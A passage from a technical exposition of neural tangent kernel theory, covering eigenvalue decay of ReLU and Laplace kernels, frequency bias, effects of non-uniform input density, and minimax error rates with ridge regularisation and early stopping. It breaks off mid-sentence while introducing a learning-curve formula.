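where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For fixed d, N(k) grows as k^(d−2), so about k^(d−1) harmonics have degree k or less. The i-th largest eigenvalue therefore belongs to a degree of about i^(1/(d−1)), and k^(−d) becomes i^(−d/(d−1)).

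The exponent d/(d − 1) is 2 on the circle (d = 2), 1.5 for d = 3 and 1.11 for d = 10. It must stay above 1 because the eigenvalues have a finite sum, K(x,x) = 1/2. In high dimensions, the eigenvalues therefore decay almost as slowly as a power law with a finite sum can.

A finite kernel norm is a strict condition on the target. Taking s derivatives multiplies the coefficients at degree k by roughly k^s, while the squared norm weights the squared coefficients by k^d, so the norm is finite if the target has about d/2 derivatives (five in 10 dimensions). Bietti and Mairal proved this for even functions (g(−x) = g(x)) with bounded derivatives up to some order of at least d/2.

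### The kink where two inputs coincide

The eigenvalues decay slowly because the kernel K has a kink. As the angle θ between two inputs on the circle passes through zero, K rises to 1/2 with slope 1/(2π) and then falls with slope −1/(2π). Smooth waves can add up to this sharp peak only if they include many high frequencies, so the eigenvalues at those frequencies cannot be very small.

Integrating by parts twice shows that a kink at θ₀, where the slope of K changes by J, contributes −(J/k²) cos kθ₀ to the integral of K(θ) cos kθ around the circle. Here J = −1/π, so dividing by 2π to get an average gives a contribution of cos kθ₀/(2π²k²).

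The kernel has a second kink of the same size at θ = 180°, where the two inputs are opposite. For even k, cos kθ is 1 at both kinks, so their contributions add up to 1/(π²k²), the leading term of the formula above. For odd k, cos kθ is −1 at 180°, so the contributions cancel.

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, turned this into a theorem for any dimension and many kernels. Near θ = 0, the angle is about √(2(1 − t)), so a kink in θ is a square-root term in t. Suppose that, apart from a polynomial and smaller terms, the kernel behaves like c(1 − t)^ν near t = 1 and like c'(1 + t)^ν near t = −1, where ν is not an integer. Then the eigenvalues at large k are proportional to

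- (c + c')k^(−d−2ν+1) for even k,
- (c − c')k^(−d−2ν+1) for odd k.

The theorem also requires the kernel to be smooth between the two endpoints and its expansions at those endpoints to remain valid after differentiation. For K, ν = 1/2 and c = c' = −1/(√2π), so the eigenvalues decay as k^(−d) for even degrees, while the contributions from c and c' cancel for odd degrees.

### The missing odd degrees

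Bietti and Mairal proved that the eigenvalues at odd degrees above 1 are exactly zero, because the only odd term in K = t/4 + t arcsin(t)/(2π) is t/4, which is linear. Cancellation of the leading terms alone would still allow small nonzero eigenvalues at those degrees.

Basri and colleagues (2019) trained only the output weights of a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units on 51 points on the circle, labelled by cos 3φ. The network matched all 51 labels by combining even frequencies, but its predictions between the points were far off. When they instead trained the first layer on 1,001 points, gradient descent made no significant progress on odd frequencies from 3 upwards.

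The problem is easy to miss in the kernel matrix of a finite sample, because the matrix's eigenvalues are all positive when no two inputs are parallel. Basri and colleagues found that the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues resemble the low odd frequencies. For a target such as cos 3φ, the test error does not become small however many examples are used, so yᵀH⁻¹y must grow at least in proportion to n.

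Biases remove this defect. Basri and colleagues append a constant 1 to each input, divide by √2 to restore length 1, and start the biases at zero. The kernel becomes

(t + 1)(π − arccos t)/(4π).

The factor t + 1 is zero for opposite inputs, which flattens the kink at 180°. The kink at 0° remains and contributes equally to even and odd degrees. On the circle, the eigenvalues are now:

| Frequency | Eigenvalue, no biases | Eigenvalue, with biases |
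|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0020 |

The squared kernel norm of cos 3φ drops from infinity to 89, but that of cos 2φ doubles from 8.9 to 17.8 because rescaling the input halves the eigenvalues at even frequencies.

### Kernels with the same kink, and smoother ones

Quite different kernels can share the same exponent, since only the kink affects it. The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x'‖), is standard in machine learning and isn't derived from a network. On the sphere, ‖x − x'‖ = √(2(1 − t)), so the Laplace kernel has the same square-root term as the tangent kernel. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that its eigenvalues also fall as k^(−d), and that it can represent exactly the same functions with finite norm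 as the two-layer tangent kernel with biases.

For deeper ReLU networks, they proved only that the eigenvalues decay no faster than k^(−d). Bietti and Bach showed that the exact rate is again k^(−d) at any depth. Adding layers multiplies the kernel's square-root term by a constant but does not change its exponent. The added layers also make the odd eigenvalues positive in networks without biases.

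| Kernel | Leading non-polynomial term near t = 1 | Decay in degree k |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU, first layer trained | (1 − t)^(1/2) | k^(−d), even degrees only unless there are biases |
| Two-layer ReLU, output weights trained | (1 − t)^(3/2) | k^(−d−2), even degrees only |
| Deep ReLU tangent kernel | (1 − t)^(1/2) | k^(−d) |
| Laplace | (1 − t)^(1/2) | k^(−d) |
| Gaussian, or tangent kernel of a smooth activation | none | faster than any power of k |

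The last row applies to infinitely differentiable activations whose derivatives have a finite mean square under Gaussian inputs. Their kernels have no kink, so only very smooth functions have a finite norm.

Geifman and colleagues numerically found slopes of −1.94 on the circle and −2.75 on the sphere in three dimensions, for both the Laplace kernel and a six-layer tangent kernel. The theoretical slopes at high frequencies are −2 and −3.

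The kernels also perform similarly on images. Bietti and Bach trained classifiers on 50,000 MNIST digits, penalising the kernel norm. Tangent kernels of networks with two to five layers reached 98.46% to 98.53% accuracy on new digits, and the Laplace kernel reached 98.39%. Kernels that correspond to training only the last layer have eigenvalues that decay faster, and they did slightly better, at 98.60% to 98.67%. Bietti and Bach suggest that these tasks may be easy enough for a smoother kernel to do better.

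Slower eigenvalue decay helped in a harder synthetic test, where the target in four dimensions jumped from 0 to 1. All the kernels improved at a similar rate when the penalty could be as small as necessary. But when the penalty had a lower limit, which stands in for a limit on training time, the tangent and Laplace kernels did better than the others on large samples.

### Many dimensions and few degrees

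The rate k^(−d) applies to degrees k much larger than d, which are irrelevant in high dimensions. The sphere in 100 dimensions has about 7 × 10⁵⁸ harmonics of degree 100 or less, and no dataset is large enough to tell them apart. The useful regime in high dimensions is large d with k small and fixed.

Setting x = x' in Mercer's formula splits K(x,x) = 1/2 into one contribution per degree, equal to N(k)μ(k). When d is large, t is typically only about 1/√d in size, so the degree-k part of the kernel comes almost entirely from the term a_k t^k in its power series. The contribution of degree k is therefore close to a_k. Since N(k) is about d^k/k!,

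μ(k) ≈ k! a_k/d^k.

Bietti and Bach show that the coefficients a_k can be recovered from the eigenvalues in this limit and shrink only as k^(−ν−1), which is k^(−3/2) for the square-root kink.

The kernel without biases has one exception to the d^(−k) pattern. Its power series has no constant term, so μ(0) is about 1/(2πd) instead of being of order 1. For d = 100, the one-dimensional integral gives:

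| Degree | Number of harmonics | Eigenvalue, no biases | Eigenvalue, with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Listed from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues stay constant over long stretches and drop between them. Without biases, they drop by a factor of about 5,200 from degree 2 to degree 4. Extending the k^(−d) law down to these degrees would give a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for d = 100.

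The small eigenvalues still make up much of the sum K(x,x) because there are so many of them. For a network without biases, the 100 linear functions account for half of K(x,x), the degree-2 harmonics for 32% and the degree-4 harmonics for 5%.

The number of harmonics of each degree also limits what the expanded model can learn from n training examples. After training from zero output, the model is a combination of the n functions K(x_i,x), one per example, so it can determine at most n independent coefficients. An arbitrary combination of degree-2 harmonics has 5,049 coefficients, and one of degree-3 harmonics has 171,600, which is why test error can fall in steps as n grows.

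Arora and colleagues' bound requires far more data than this. A degree-2 target with mean square 1 has a squared norm of 1/μ(2), or about 32,000 without biases. Reducing the bound's main term to 0.1 then requires 6.3 million examples, more than 1,000 times the number of degree-2 harmonics.

Smooth activations follow the same formula with their own coefficients a_k. Their low-degree eigenvalues are also of order d^(−k) when a_k is nonzero, so whether the activation has a kink matters much less in 100 dimensions than on the circle.

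### Slow fitting of high frequencies

The number of gradient steps needed to fit an eigenfunction is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. With the eigenvalues in the table for d = 100 and no biases, a degree-2 component takes 79 times as long to fit as a linear one, and a degree-4 component about 400,000 times as long. In low dimensions, the time grows as k^d at high frequencies k. This tendency to fit low frequencies first is called frequency bias or spectral bias.

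*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) gave an upper bound of order 1/k on the rate at which the error at frequency k changes, for one-dimensional targets with only that frequency. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) derived separate convergence rates along the different eigenfunctions for two-layer ReLU networks.

Basri and colleagues (2019) measured the effect directly. They labelled uniformly distributed inputs with a single harmonic and trained networks until the error fell to 5% of its initial value, repeating this for a range of frequencies k. Training time grew as a power of k, and the table gives the exponent. For two-layer networks without biases, the table covers only even frequencies.

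| Network | Inputs | Predicted power | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, no biases | Circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| Two-layer, with biases | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers | Circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| Two-layer, no biases | Sphere, d = 3 | 3 | 2.74 |
| Two-layer, with biases | Sphere, d = 3 | 3 | 2.87 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers | Sphere, d = 3 | 3 | 3.13 |

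The two-layer networks had 4,000 hidden units on the circle and 16,000 on the sphere, but the deep networks had only 256 units per layer. The prediction therefore holds for networks much narrower than those for which anyone has proved it. With the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, the measured power on the circle was 2.34.

Another of their examples matches the predicted order of learning but not the predicted rate. A network trained on the sum of two sine waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000. That is a ratio of about 440, whereas the quadratic law predicts about 12.

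Higher frequencies also need more examples. On the circle with biases, the squared kernel norm of cos kφ is about π²k², so bringing the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound down to 0.1 takes about 2,000k² examples, or roughly 18,000 for k = 3 and 200,000 for k = 10.

Frequency bias can protect against noisy labels if training stops early. Basri and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits after randomly changing half of the labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test digits first rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

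### Inputs that are not uniform

Real inputs do not cover a sphere evenly. If their density stays between a and b times the uniform density, each eigenvalue stays between a and b times its value under the uniform density, so the decay exponent is unchanged. This comparison fails when some regions contain no data, because a is then zero.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, proved that the exponent survives this too. Their inputs can lie anywhere in d-dimensional space. Appending a constant 1 and rescaling to length 1 moves them onto the upper half of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions, where the lower half is always empty. The main step of the proof shows that restricting a kernel of this type to part of the sphere does not change its decay rate. Replacing d with d + 1 in i^(−d/(d−1)) then gives

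i^(−(d+1)/d).

The density p(x) must be Riemann-integrable and at most a constant times (1 + ‖x‖²)^(−(d+3)/2), which holds for bounded densities on a bounded region and for Gaussian inputs. The theorem covers ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers. Li, Yu and colleagues say it extends to other architectures whose kernels can be mapped to the sphere in the same way. For two-layer networks with inputs on an interval, they cite an earlier proof that the eigenvalues decay as i^(−2), which matches the theorem's rate for d = 1.

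Density conditions of this kind are still standard. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) derives error bounds for two-layer ReLU networks with biases on a bounded region, assuming that the density is bounded and stays above some positive value on at least one small ball. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves optimal error rates for deep ReLU networks that also depend on the decay exponent.

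When the input density is not uniform, the eigenfunctions change more than the eigenvalues do. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) solved the case of a circle divided into regions of constant density, for two-layer networks with biases. Each eigenfunction is still a wave, but its local frequency is proportional to the square root of the local density. All the eigenvalues are multiplied by the same factor, (∫√p)²/(2π), where p is the density over the angle.

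In one example from Basri and colleagues (2020), three equal arcs have densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The factor is 0.93, so the eigenvalues barely change, but the waves oscillate twice as fast on the densest arc as on the sparsest. For several densities, they compared their formula with eigenvalues computed from 50,000 points and found a close match.

As a result, a network fits the same frequency faster where data is dense. The time to learn a harmonic of degree k near an input x grows as k^d/p(x). The paper's experiments support this rate in higher dimensions, although its explicit solution covers only the circle. Early stopping is therefore less effective at filtering out noise. In the paper's illustration, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit a low-frequency wave in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency wave in the dense region. If the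 high-frequency wave were noise, no single stopping time would suit both regions.

There is less evidence for real datasets. Geifman and colleagues estimated spectra on Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, and found that the eigenvalues of the tangent and Laplace kernels again decayed at similar rates. St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that the theorems on the whole spectrum assume a distribution with a density and do not extend to discrete data. For an arbitrary fixed dataset, they cite only a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, and this bound depends on how far apart the inputs are.

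The relevant dimension may also be much smaller than the number of input coordinates. Basri and colleagues (2019) placed a circle at a random orientation in 30 dimensions, and the training time of their residual network still grew as k^2.11. The two-layer kernel without biases is exactly the same on this circle as on one in two dimensions, because it depends only on inner products between inputs. If photographs lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than pixels, the dimension of that set would determine the exponent, but the density theorem does not cover such data.

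## Error rates from target smoothness and eigenvalue decay together

The number of examples a network needs to reach a given test error depends on both the eigenvalue decay and how quickly the target's coefficients c_j shrink along the same eigenfunctions. If both follow power laws, a short calculation gives the rate at which the error falls as n grows, even with noisy labels.

Suppose each label is y_i = g(x_i) + noise, where the noise is independent across examples, with mean zero and variance V. The squared weight change needed to fit these labels exactly grows at least in proportion to n, so Arora and colleagues' bound does not shrink with more data. Training therefore has to stop before it fits the labels exactly. Below, error means the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over new inputs, so it excludes noise in the test labels.

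### Ridge regularisation and early stopping

Ridge regularisation minimises the mean squared training error plus ρ times the squared length of the weight change. The fit reproduces a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + nρ) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ_i.

Early stopping uses no penalty and ends gradient descent after k steps. The fraction is then 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^k, or about 1 − exp(−ηkλ_i).

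Both fractions are close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones. The change occurs around λ_i = nρ for ridge and λ_i = 1/(ηk) for early stopping, so the two methods roughly match when ρ = 1/t, where t = ηkn is the training time.

For the earlier two inputs, 10° apart with labels 1 and 0, 46 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1 reproduce 99% of the labels' average and 15% of their difference. The matching ridge fit, with ρ = 1/9.2, reproduces 82% and 14%. The two methods fit the difference (the slow direction) almost equally, but ridge also shrinks the average (the fast direction). That extra shrinkage matters for very smooth targets.

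### Bias, variance and effective dimension

Since λ_j is roughly nμ_j, ridge reproduces a fraction μ_j/(μ_j + ρ) of each target coefficient c_j. The missing part is the bias, and its square adds up to

Σ_j (ρ/(μ_j + ρ))² c_j².

The noise adds an error to each estimated coefficient. Estimating c_j means averaging y_i e_j(x_i) over the n examples, and since e_j has mean square 1, the noise contributes a variance of V/n. Ridge shrinks this error by the same fraction as the coefficient, so the total variance is

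(V/n) Σ_j (μ_j/(μ_j + ρ))² ≤ V D(ρ)/n, where D(ρ) = Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + ρ).

D(ρ) is the effective dimension. Each eigenfunction adds almost 1 to it if μ_j is far above ρ, and almost nothing if μ_j is far below ρ. Ordinary linear regression with p weights has a variance of about Vp/n, so a network with millions of weights behaves here like a regression with D(ρ) weights.

If μ_j = j^(−β) with β above 1, about ρ^(−1/β) eigenvalues exceed ρ. The smaller ones add at most the sum of their μ_j/ρ, which is also of order ρ^(−1/β), so D(ρ) is of that order too. The constant is (π/β)/sin(π/β), which is 2.4 for β = 1.5 but 10 for β = 1.1, because the many tiny eigenvalues then have a large combined contribution.

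A source condition describes the target. It requires

R² = Σ_j c_j²/μ_j^s

to be finite for some exponent s. For s = 0, this only says that the target has a finite mean square, and for s = 1, R is the kernel norm. A larger s means that the coefficients fall faster relative to the eigenvalues. With μ_j = j^(−β), c_j² has to fall slightly faster than j^(−sβ−1).

Each term of the squared bias equals ρ²μ_j^s/(μ_j + ρ)² times c_j²/μ_j^s. For s up to 2, the first factor is at most ρ²/(μ_j + ρ)^(2−s), which is at most ρ^s. The squared bias is therefore at most ρ^s R².

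A smaller ρ reduces the bias but increases the variance. Setting ρ^s equal to (V/n)ρ^(−1/β), with R = 1, gives ρ = (V/n)^(β/(sβ+1)) and a squared error of order

(V/n)^(sβ/(sβ+1)).

For example, let β = 1.5, s = 1, V = 0.1 and n = 10,000. Then ρ = 0.001, the effective dimension is about 240, the variance is at most 0.0024 and the squared bias at most 0.001. With ten times the data and a new choice of ρ, the error falls by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4.

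On the circle, a network with biases has β = 2. A square wave has squared coefficients that fall as 1/k², so it satisfies the source condition for s below 1/2, and the error exponent can approach 0.5. A triangle wave has kinks but no jumps, and its squared coefficients fall as 1/k⁴. It therefore satisfies the condition for s below 3/2, and the exponent can approach 0.75.

This derivation treats the eigenfunctions as exactly uncorrelated on the sample. A proof also has to bound how far a random sample departs from that, which is harder when s is below 1 and the target has no finite kernel norm.

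### The matching lower bound

No method can achieve a better exponent for every target that satisfies the source condition. Targets that use only eigenfunctions J + 1 to 2J, with coefficients +a or −a, show why. The source condition allows a² to be of order J^(−sβ−1).

An estimate of one coefficient from n noisy labels has a variance of about V/n. If a² is no larger than that, the learner often gets the sign wrong. The two are equal when J = (n/V)^(1/(sβ+1)). A constant share of the J signs is then wrong, and the squared error is of order

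J a² = J^(−sβ) = (V/n)^(sβ/(sβ+1)),

the same as the upper bound. In the numerical example J is 100, which is also the number of eigenvalues above ρ.

Statisticians call such a rate minimax optimal, because it minimises the error on the worst target in a class. Li and colleagues note that another method may still do much better on a particular target. The lower bound also requires the eigenvalues to fall no faster than j^(−β), while the upper bound only requires them to fall at least that fast.

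### Saturation

Ridge stops benefiting from further smoothness once s exceeds 2. Even if the target lies entirely along the first eigenfunction, ridge leaves out a fraction of about ρ/μ_1 of it, so the squared bias never shrinks faster than ρ². Li and colleagues report that the error then cannot fall faster than n^(−2β/(2β+1)) for any choice of ρ.

Early stopping leaves out a fraction exp(−tμ_j) instead. The maximum of exp(−2tμ)μ^s over μ is (s/(2et))^s, so the squared bias is of order t^(−s) for every s. With β = 1.5 and s = 4, ten times the data reduces the error by a factor of about 7 with early stopping and by less than 6 with ridge.

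### The curse of dimension

For ReLU networks with biases and inputs that fill a region in d dimensions, the previous section gave β = (d + 1)/d. If the target has a finite kernel norm (s = 1), the error exponent is (d + 1)/(2d + 1), which is 0.6 for d = 2 and 0.52 for d = 10. The exponent never falls below 1/2, so the dimension seems to have little effect on it.

But a finite kernel norm is a much stronger assumption in high dimensions. El Khoury and colleagues show that, for s up to 1 on a region such as a ball or a cube, the source condition holds exactly when the target has s(d + 1)/2 derivatives with finite mean square. (Fractional numbers of derivatives have a definition too.) A target with r derivatives therefore has s = 2r/(d + 1), and sβ = 2r/d. The squared error is of order

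n^(−2r/(2r+d)).

This rate no longer depends on the kernel's own exponent, and it is the classical rate for estimating a function with r derivatives by any method. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the squared error.

| Input dimension | Exponent, one derivative | Data to halve the error | Exponent, finite kernel norm | Derivatives needed | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
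| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 0.29 | 11 times | 0.55 | 3 | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 times | 0.52 | 5.5 | 3.8 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 × 10¹⁵ times | 0.50 | 50.5 | 4.0 times |

The last row is only an extrapolation, since no dataset in 100 dimensions is large enough to reach the degrees where the power law holds.

A random initial output can cause the curse of dimensionality even when the target is very smooth. Most theorems in this area cancel the initial output f_0 by pairing units with opposite signs. Without the pairing, gradient descent has to learn the target minus the initial output, g − f_0, and a random ReLU network f_0 has a kink for every hidden unit. Li and colleagues cite a result that, with independent standard Gaussian starting weights, a very wide network's error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), the rate for a function with 1.5 derivatives, however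 smooth the target is. At that rate, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes about 20 times the data.

### Beating the n^(−1/2) rate

The norm-based bound of Arora and colleagues falls as n^(−1/2), and it uses only one fact about the eigenvalues, namely their sum of 1/2. The same fact alone gives D(ρ) ≤ 1/(2ρ). For s = 1, the squared error is then at most ρ‖g‖² + V/(2ρn), and the best choice of ρ makes this

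√(2V‖g‖²/n).

For V = 1, this is the same expression as their limit √(2‖g‖²/n), although their theorem concerns a different loss and noiseless labels. Knowing that the eigenvalues decay as j^(−β) reduces the effective dimension from order 1/ρ to order ρ^(−1/β), which raises the exponent from 1/2 to β/(β + 1). For rough targets with s below 1/β, the exponent is less than 1/2.

Rademacher complexity can also take eigenvalue decay into account. As Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, the usual version measures a whole class of functions, even though a good learning algorithm picks functions with small errors. Local Rademacher complexity measures only the functions in a small neighbourhood.

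Consider differences between a predictor and the target with kernel norm at most B and mean square at most r. Random signs correlate with each eigenfunction at a level of about 1/√n. The mean-square limit restricts how far a function can exploit the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and the norm limit restricts the others. The complexity is therefore of order

√(Σ_j min(r, B²μ_j)/n).

Without the limit r, the sum is B²/2 and we recover the earlier value B/√(2n). With the limit, the sum is of order r^(1−1/β) for B = 1. The error bound is the value of r at which the complexity equals r. Noise can hide a difference between the predictor and the target only when r is below this value, where the complexity is larger than r. Solving for r gives a bound of order n^(−β/(β+1)), the same rate as the bias–variance calculation for s = 1.

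With μ_j = j^(−1.5) and B = 1, the global complexity is 0.016 and the local complexity is 0.008 for 10,000 examples. For a million examples, they fall to 0.0016 and 0.0005, respectively.

Singh and colleagues use this method to get squared prediction errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/2) for classifiers built on a deep network's gradient features. Their statistical test of whether an input variable matters is valid only if the error shrinks this fast.

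### Theorems for trained networks

These rates apply to kernel methods, so a theorem for networks must also show that the network stays close to the kernel predictor. The two must be close on new inputs, not only on the training inputs, because the error is measured on new inputs. Another obstacle is that many convergence proofs rely on the smallest eigenvalue λ_min, which tends to zero as n grows.

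Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, were the first to overcome both problems. Their algorithm uses each example once, penalises the distance from the starting weights and averages the weights over all steps. They bound the gap between network and kernel at every input without using λ_min. The error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared bias and V D(ρ)/n, with bounded labels in place of V, plus terms for optimisation and finite width.

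The proof requires a smooth activation and a width exponential in n. A separate result covers smooth approximations of ReLU for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, where β = d/(d − 1).

Another experiment tested what happens when the source condition holds for the wrong kernel. The targets were functions on the circle, built from leading eigenfunctions of the output-weight kernel, the first-layer kernel, or the sum of the two. Training the matching layer, or both layers, reduced the test error faster than training the mismatched layer. Training both layers is therefore safer when it is unclear which kernel suits the target.

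*How many Neurons do we need?* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2023) reduces the required width from exponential to polynomial for ordinary gradient descent with early stopping. The stopping time is n^(β/(sβ+1)), the reciprocal of the best ρ. For s ≥ 1, the required width grows as n^(sβ/(sβ+1)), up to logarithmic factors and powers of d, so it is roughly the reciprocal of the squared error.

With β = 1.5, s = 1 and 10,000 examples, this power is only 251, but in two dimensions the extra factors raise the requirement to about 40 million units, even with the unknown constant set to 1. The theorem also covers targets without a finite kernel norm. For these targets, the bound on the weights' distance from initialisation grows as t^((1−s)/2) instead of logarithmically.

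Like the first theorem, this one needs a smooth activation, so β = (d + 1)/d does not apply directly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, proved the optimal rate for ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers on general domains. The stopping time is n^((d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)). Their proof requires s above 1/(d + 1), or more than half a derivative. For s of at least 1, they also bound the largest squared error over a bounded region by order n^(−(s−1)(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)). At s = 1 this bound does not shrink as n grows, so it does not rule out large errors at some inputs even when the average error is small.

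Zhou and colleagues prove the same kind of rate for deep ReLU networks without using λ_min, for both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. The width is polynomial in n, d and the number of layers, but the power of n can be high. For s = 1 and β = 1.5, the width is n⁹, or 10³⁶ for 10,000 examples, not counting the factors for depth.

Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, return to two-layer networks and require bounded inputs but make no other assumption about their distribution. Their error rate is the point at which a local complexity measure of the kernel balances the error, so the rate adapts to the eigenvalue decay that the input distribution produces.

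*Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* extends the local approach to a modified two-layer ReLU network. The network mixes its hidden units with a fixed matrix, which is computed before training from additional unlabelled inputs. This matrix raises each eigenvalue of the output-weight kernel to a power of at least 5. For 10-dimensional inputs and targets that satisfy the corresponding source condition, the error exponent is at least 0.87.

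Early stopping does not saturate, so the unmodified kernel already reaches the same exponent for such smooth targets. The paper adds an explicit width at which gradient descent on both layers attains the rate.

The table compares the conditions. "Light tails" means large values are about as rare as for a Gaussian, or rarer. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps.

| Theorem | Network | Width | Labels | Training | Inputs | Target |
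|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Two-layer, smooth | Exponential in n | Bounded | Averaged SGD with penalty, one pass | Bounded | s from 1 to 2 |
| Nguyen and Mücke | Two-layer, smooth | About n^(sβ/(sβ+1)) for s ≥ 1 | Bounded | Gradient descent, stopped early | Bounded | s + 1/β > 1 |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | ReLU, two or more hidden layers | Polynomial in n and 1/λ_min | Light-tailed noise | Gradient flow, stopped early | Light tails, bounded density | Bounded, s > 1/(d + 1) |
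| Zhou and colleagues | Deep ReLU | Polynomial in n, d and depth | Bounded | Gradient descent or SGD, stopped early | Length 1 | s + 1/β > 1 |
| El Khoury and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU with biases | Polynomial in n | Bounded | Gradient flow, stopped early | Bounded region and density | s above 1/(d + 1), up to 2 |
| *Sharp Generalization* | Two-layer ReLU with fixed mixing matrix | Explicit lower limit | Light-tailed noise | Gradient descent, stopped early | Sphere, or light tails | s ≥ 5 for the output-weight kernel |

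With β = (d + 1)/d, the condition s + 1/β > 1 becomes s > 1/(d + 1), so the results cover similar targets despite their different notation.

El Khoury and colleagues also checked the rates in a two-dimensional experiment, using targets with sharp points, of the form ‖x − x_0‖^q. The theory predicts exponents of 0.51, 0.56 and 0.59 for these targets, and the measured curves followed the predicted slopes for sample sizes from 100 to 25,600. The evidence is indirect because, after subtracting a constant, they plotted the convergence of a larger optimisation problem whose error bound contains the networks' squared errors.

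### Choosing when to stop

The best stopping time depends on s and β, which are unknown in practice. One solution is to hold out some examples and choose the time with the lowest error on them. Li, Yu and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal rate if the number of held-out examples is proportional to n. It is enough to try times in a geometric sequence, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to about n.

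Another approach uses the training error alone. If the noise variance V is known, training can stop when the mean squared training error has fallen to V. However, the mean square of n noise values fluctuates by an amount of order V/√n. In the earlier example with V = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of 0.0014, compared with a total error bound of 0.0034. The fluctuation shrinks more slowly than the error, so for large n this rule cannot reliably identify when to stop. For a related method that keeps or drops whole eigenvectors, rules of this kind achieve at best a rate of n^(−1/2).

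Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, remove most of this noise by weighting the residual towards eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. They compare the weighted residual with V times the effective dimension, divided by n. Relying on a single weighting can end training too early, so their rule requires the stopping condition to hold for a range of weightings. The rule reaches the optimal rate for every s of at least 1 without using s or β as inputs, and it also selects a sufficient width. It requires V, which one can estimate from the data.

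### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Suppose that training continues for a time t = n^θ. For kernel gradient flow, Li and colleagues give the squared error as order

n^(−sθ) + n^(−(1−θ/β))

when θ is below β. The second term is the variance, since the effective dimension at time t is about t^(1/β). At θ = β, the effective dimension reaches n and the variance stops shrinking. From then on, the error is at least of order V, apart from factors smaller than any power of ln n.

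When the inputs lie on a line, the two-layer kernel's exact fit is close to joining neighbouring training points with straight lines. At a fraction u of the way between two points, label noise of variance V gives the prediction a variance of V[(1 − u)² + u²], which averages 2V/3 over the gap. More data narrows the gaps but does not reduce this average, because each prediction still depends on only two noisy labels.

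Li, Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for wide ReLU networks with several hidden layers when the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of fixed dimension. If training continues until the network fits the training data exactly, the expected error does not fall as any power of n.

Both results keep d fixed. When n and d grow together, an exact fit can predict well, because the kernel's many small eigenvalues act like a ridge penalty. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions and a network without biases, the components of degree 2 and above contribute about 0.25 to each diagonal entry of H, but typically about 0.002 to the other entries. H is therefore roughly its linear part plus 0.25 times the identity, which corresponds to a ridge penalty with nρ = 0.25. The fit reproduces about 91% of a linear target and matches the noise with narrow spikes at the training inputs, which barely affect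 predictions elsewhere.

The same idea can work in fixed dimension with a different kernel. Li and colleagues cite Haas and colleagues, who show that adding a narrow spike to a kernel can make an exact fit reach the optimal rate.

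## Predicting test error from eigenvalues and target coefficients

Test error can be far lower than the limits given by upper bounds and rates. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived a formula that estimates the average test error over random training sets for any kernel, target and sample size. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) simplified it in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. They credit Peter Sollich with first deriving it in 2001 for Gaussian processes, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression.

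### The formula

The inputs to the formula are the kernel eigenvalues μ_j, the target coefficients c_j, the noise variance V and the ridge penalty ρ, which is zero for an exact fit. The first step is to find the positive number κ that solves

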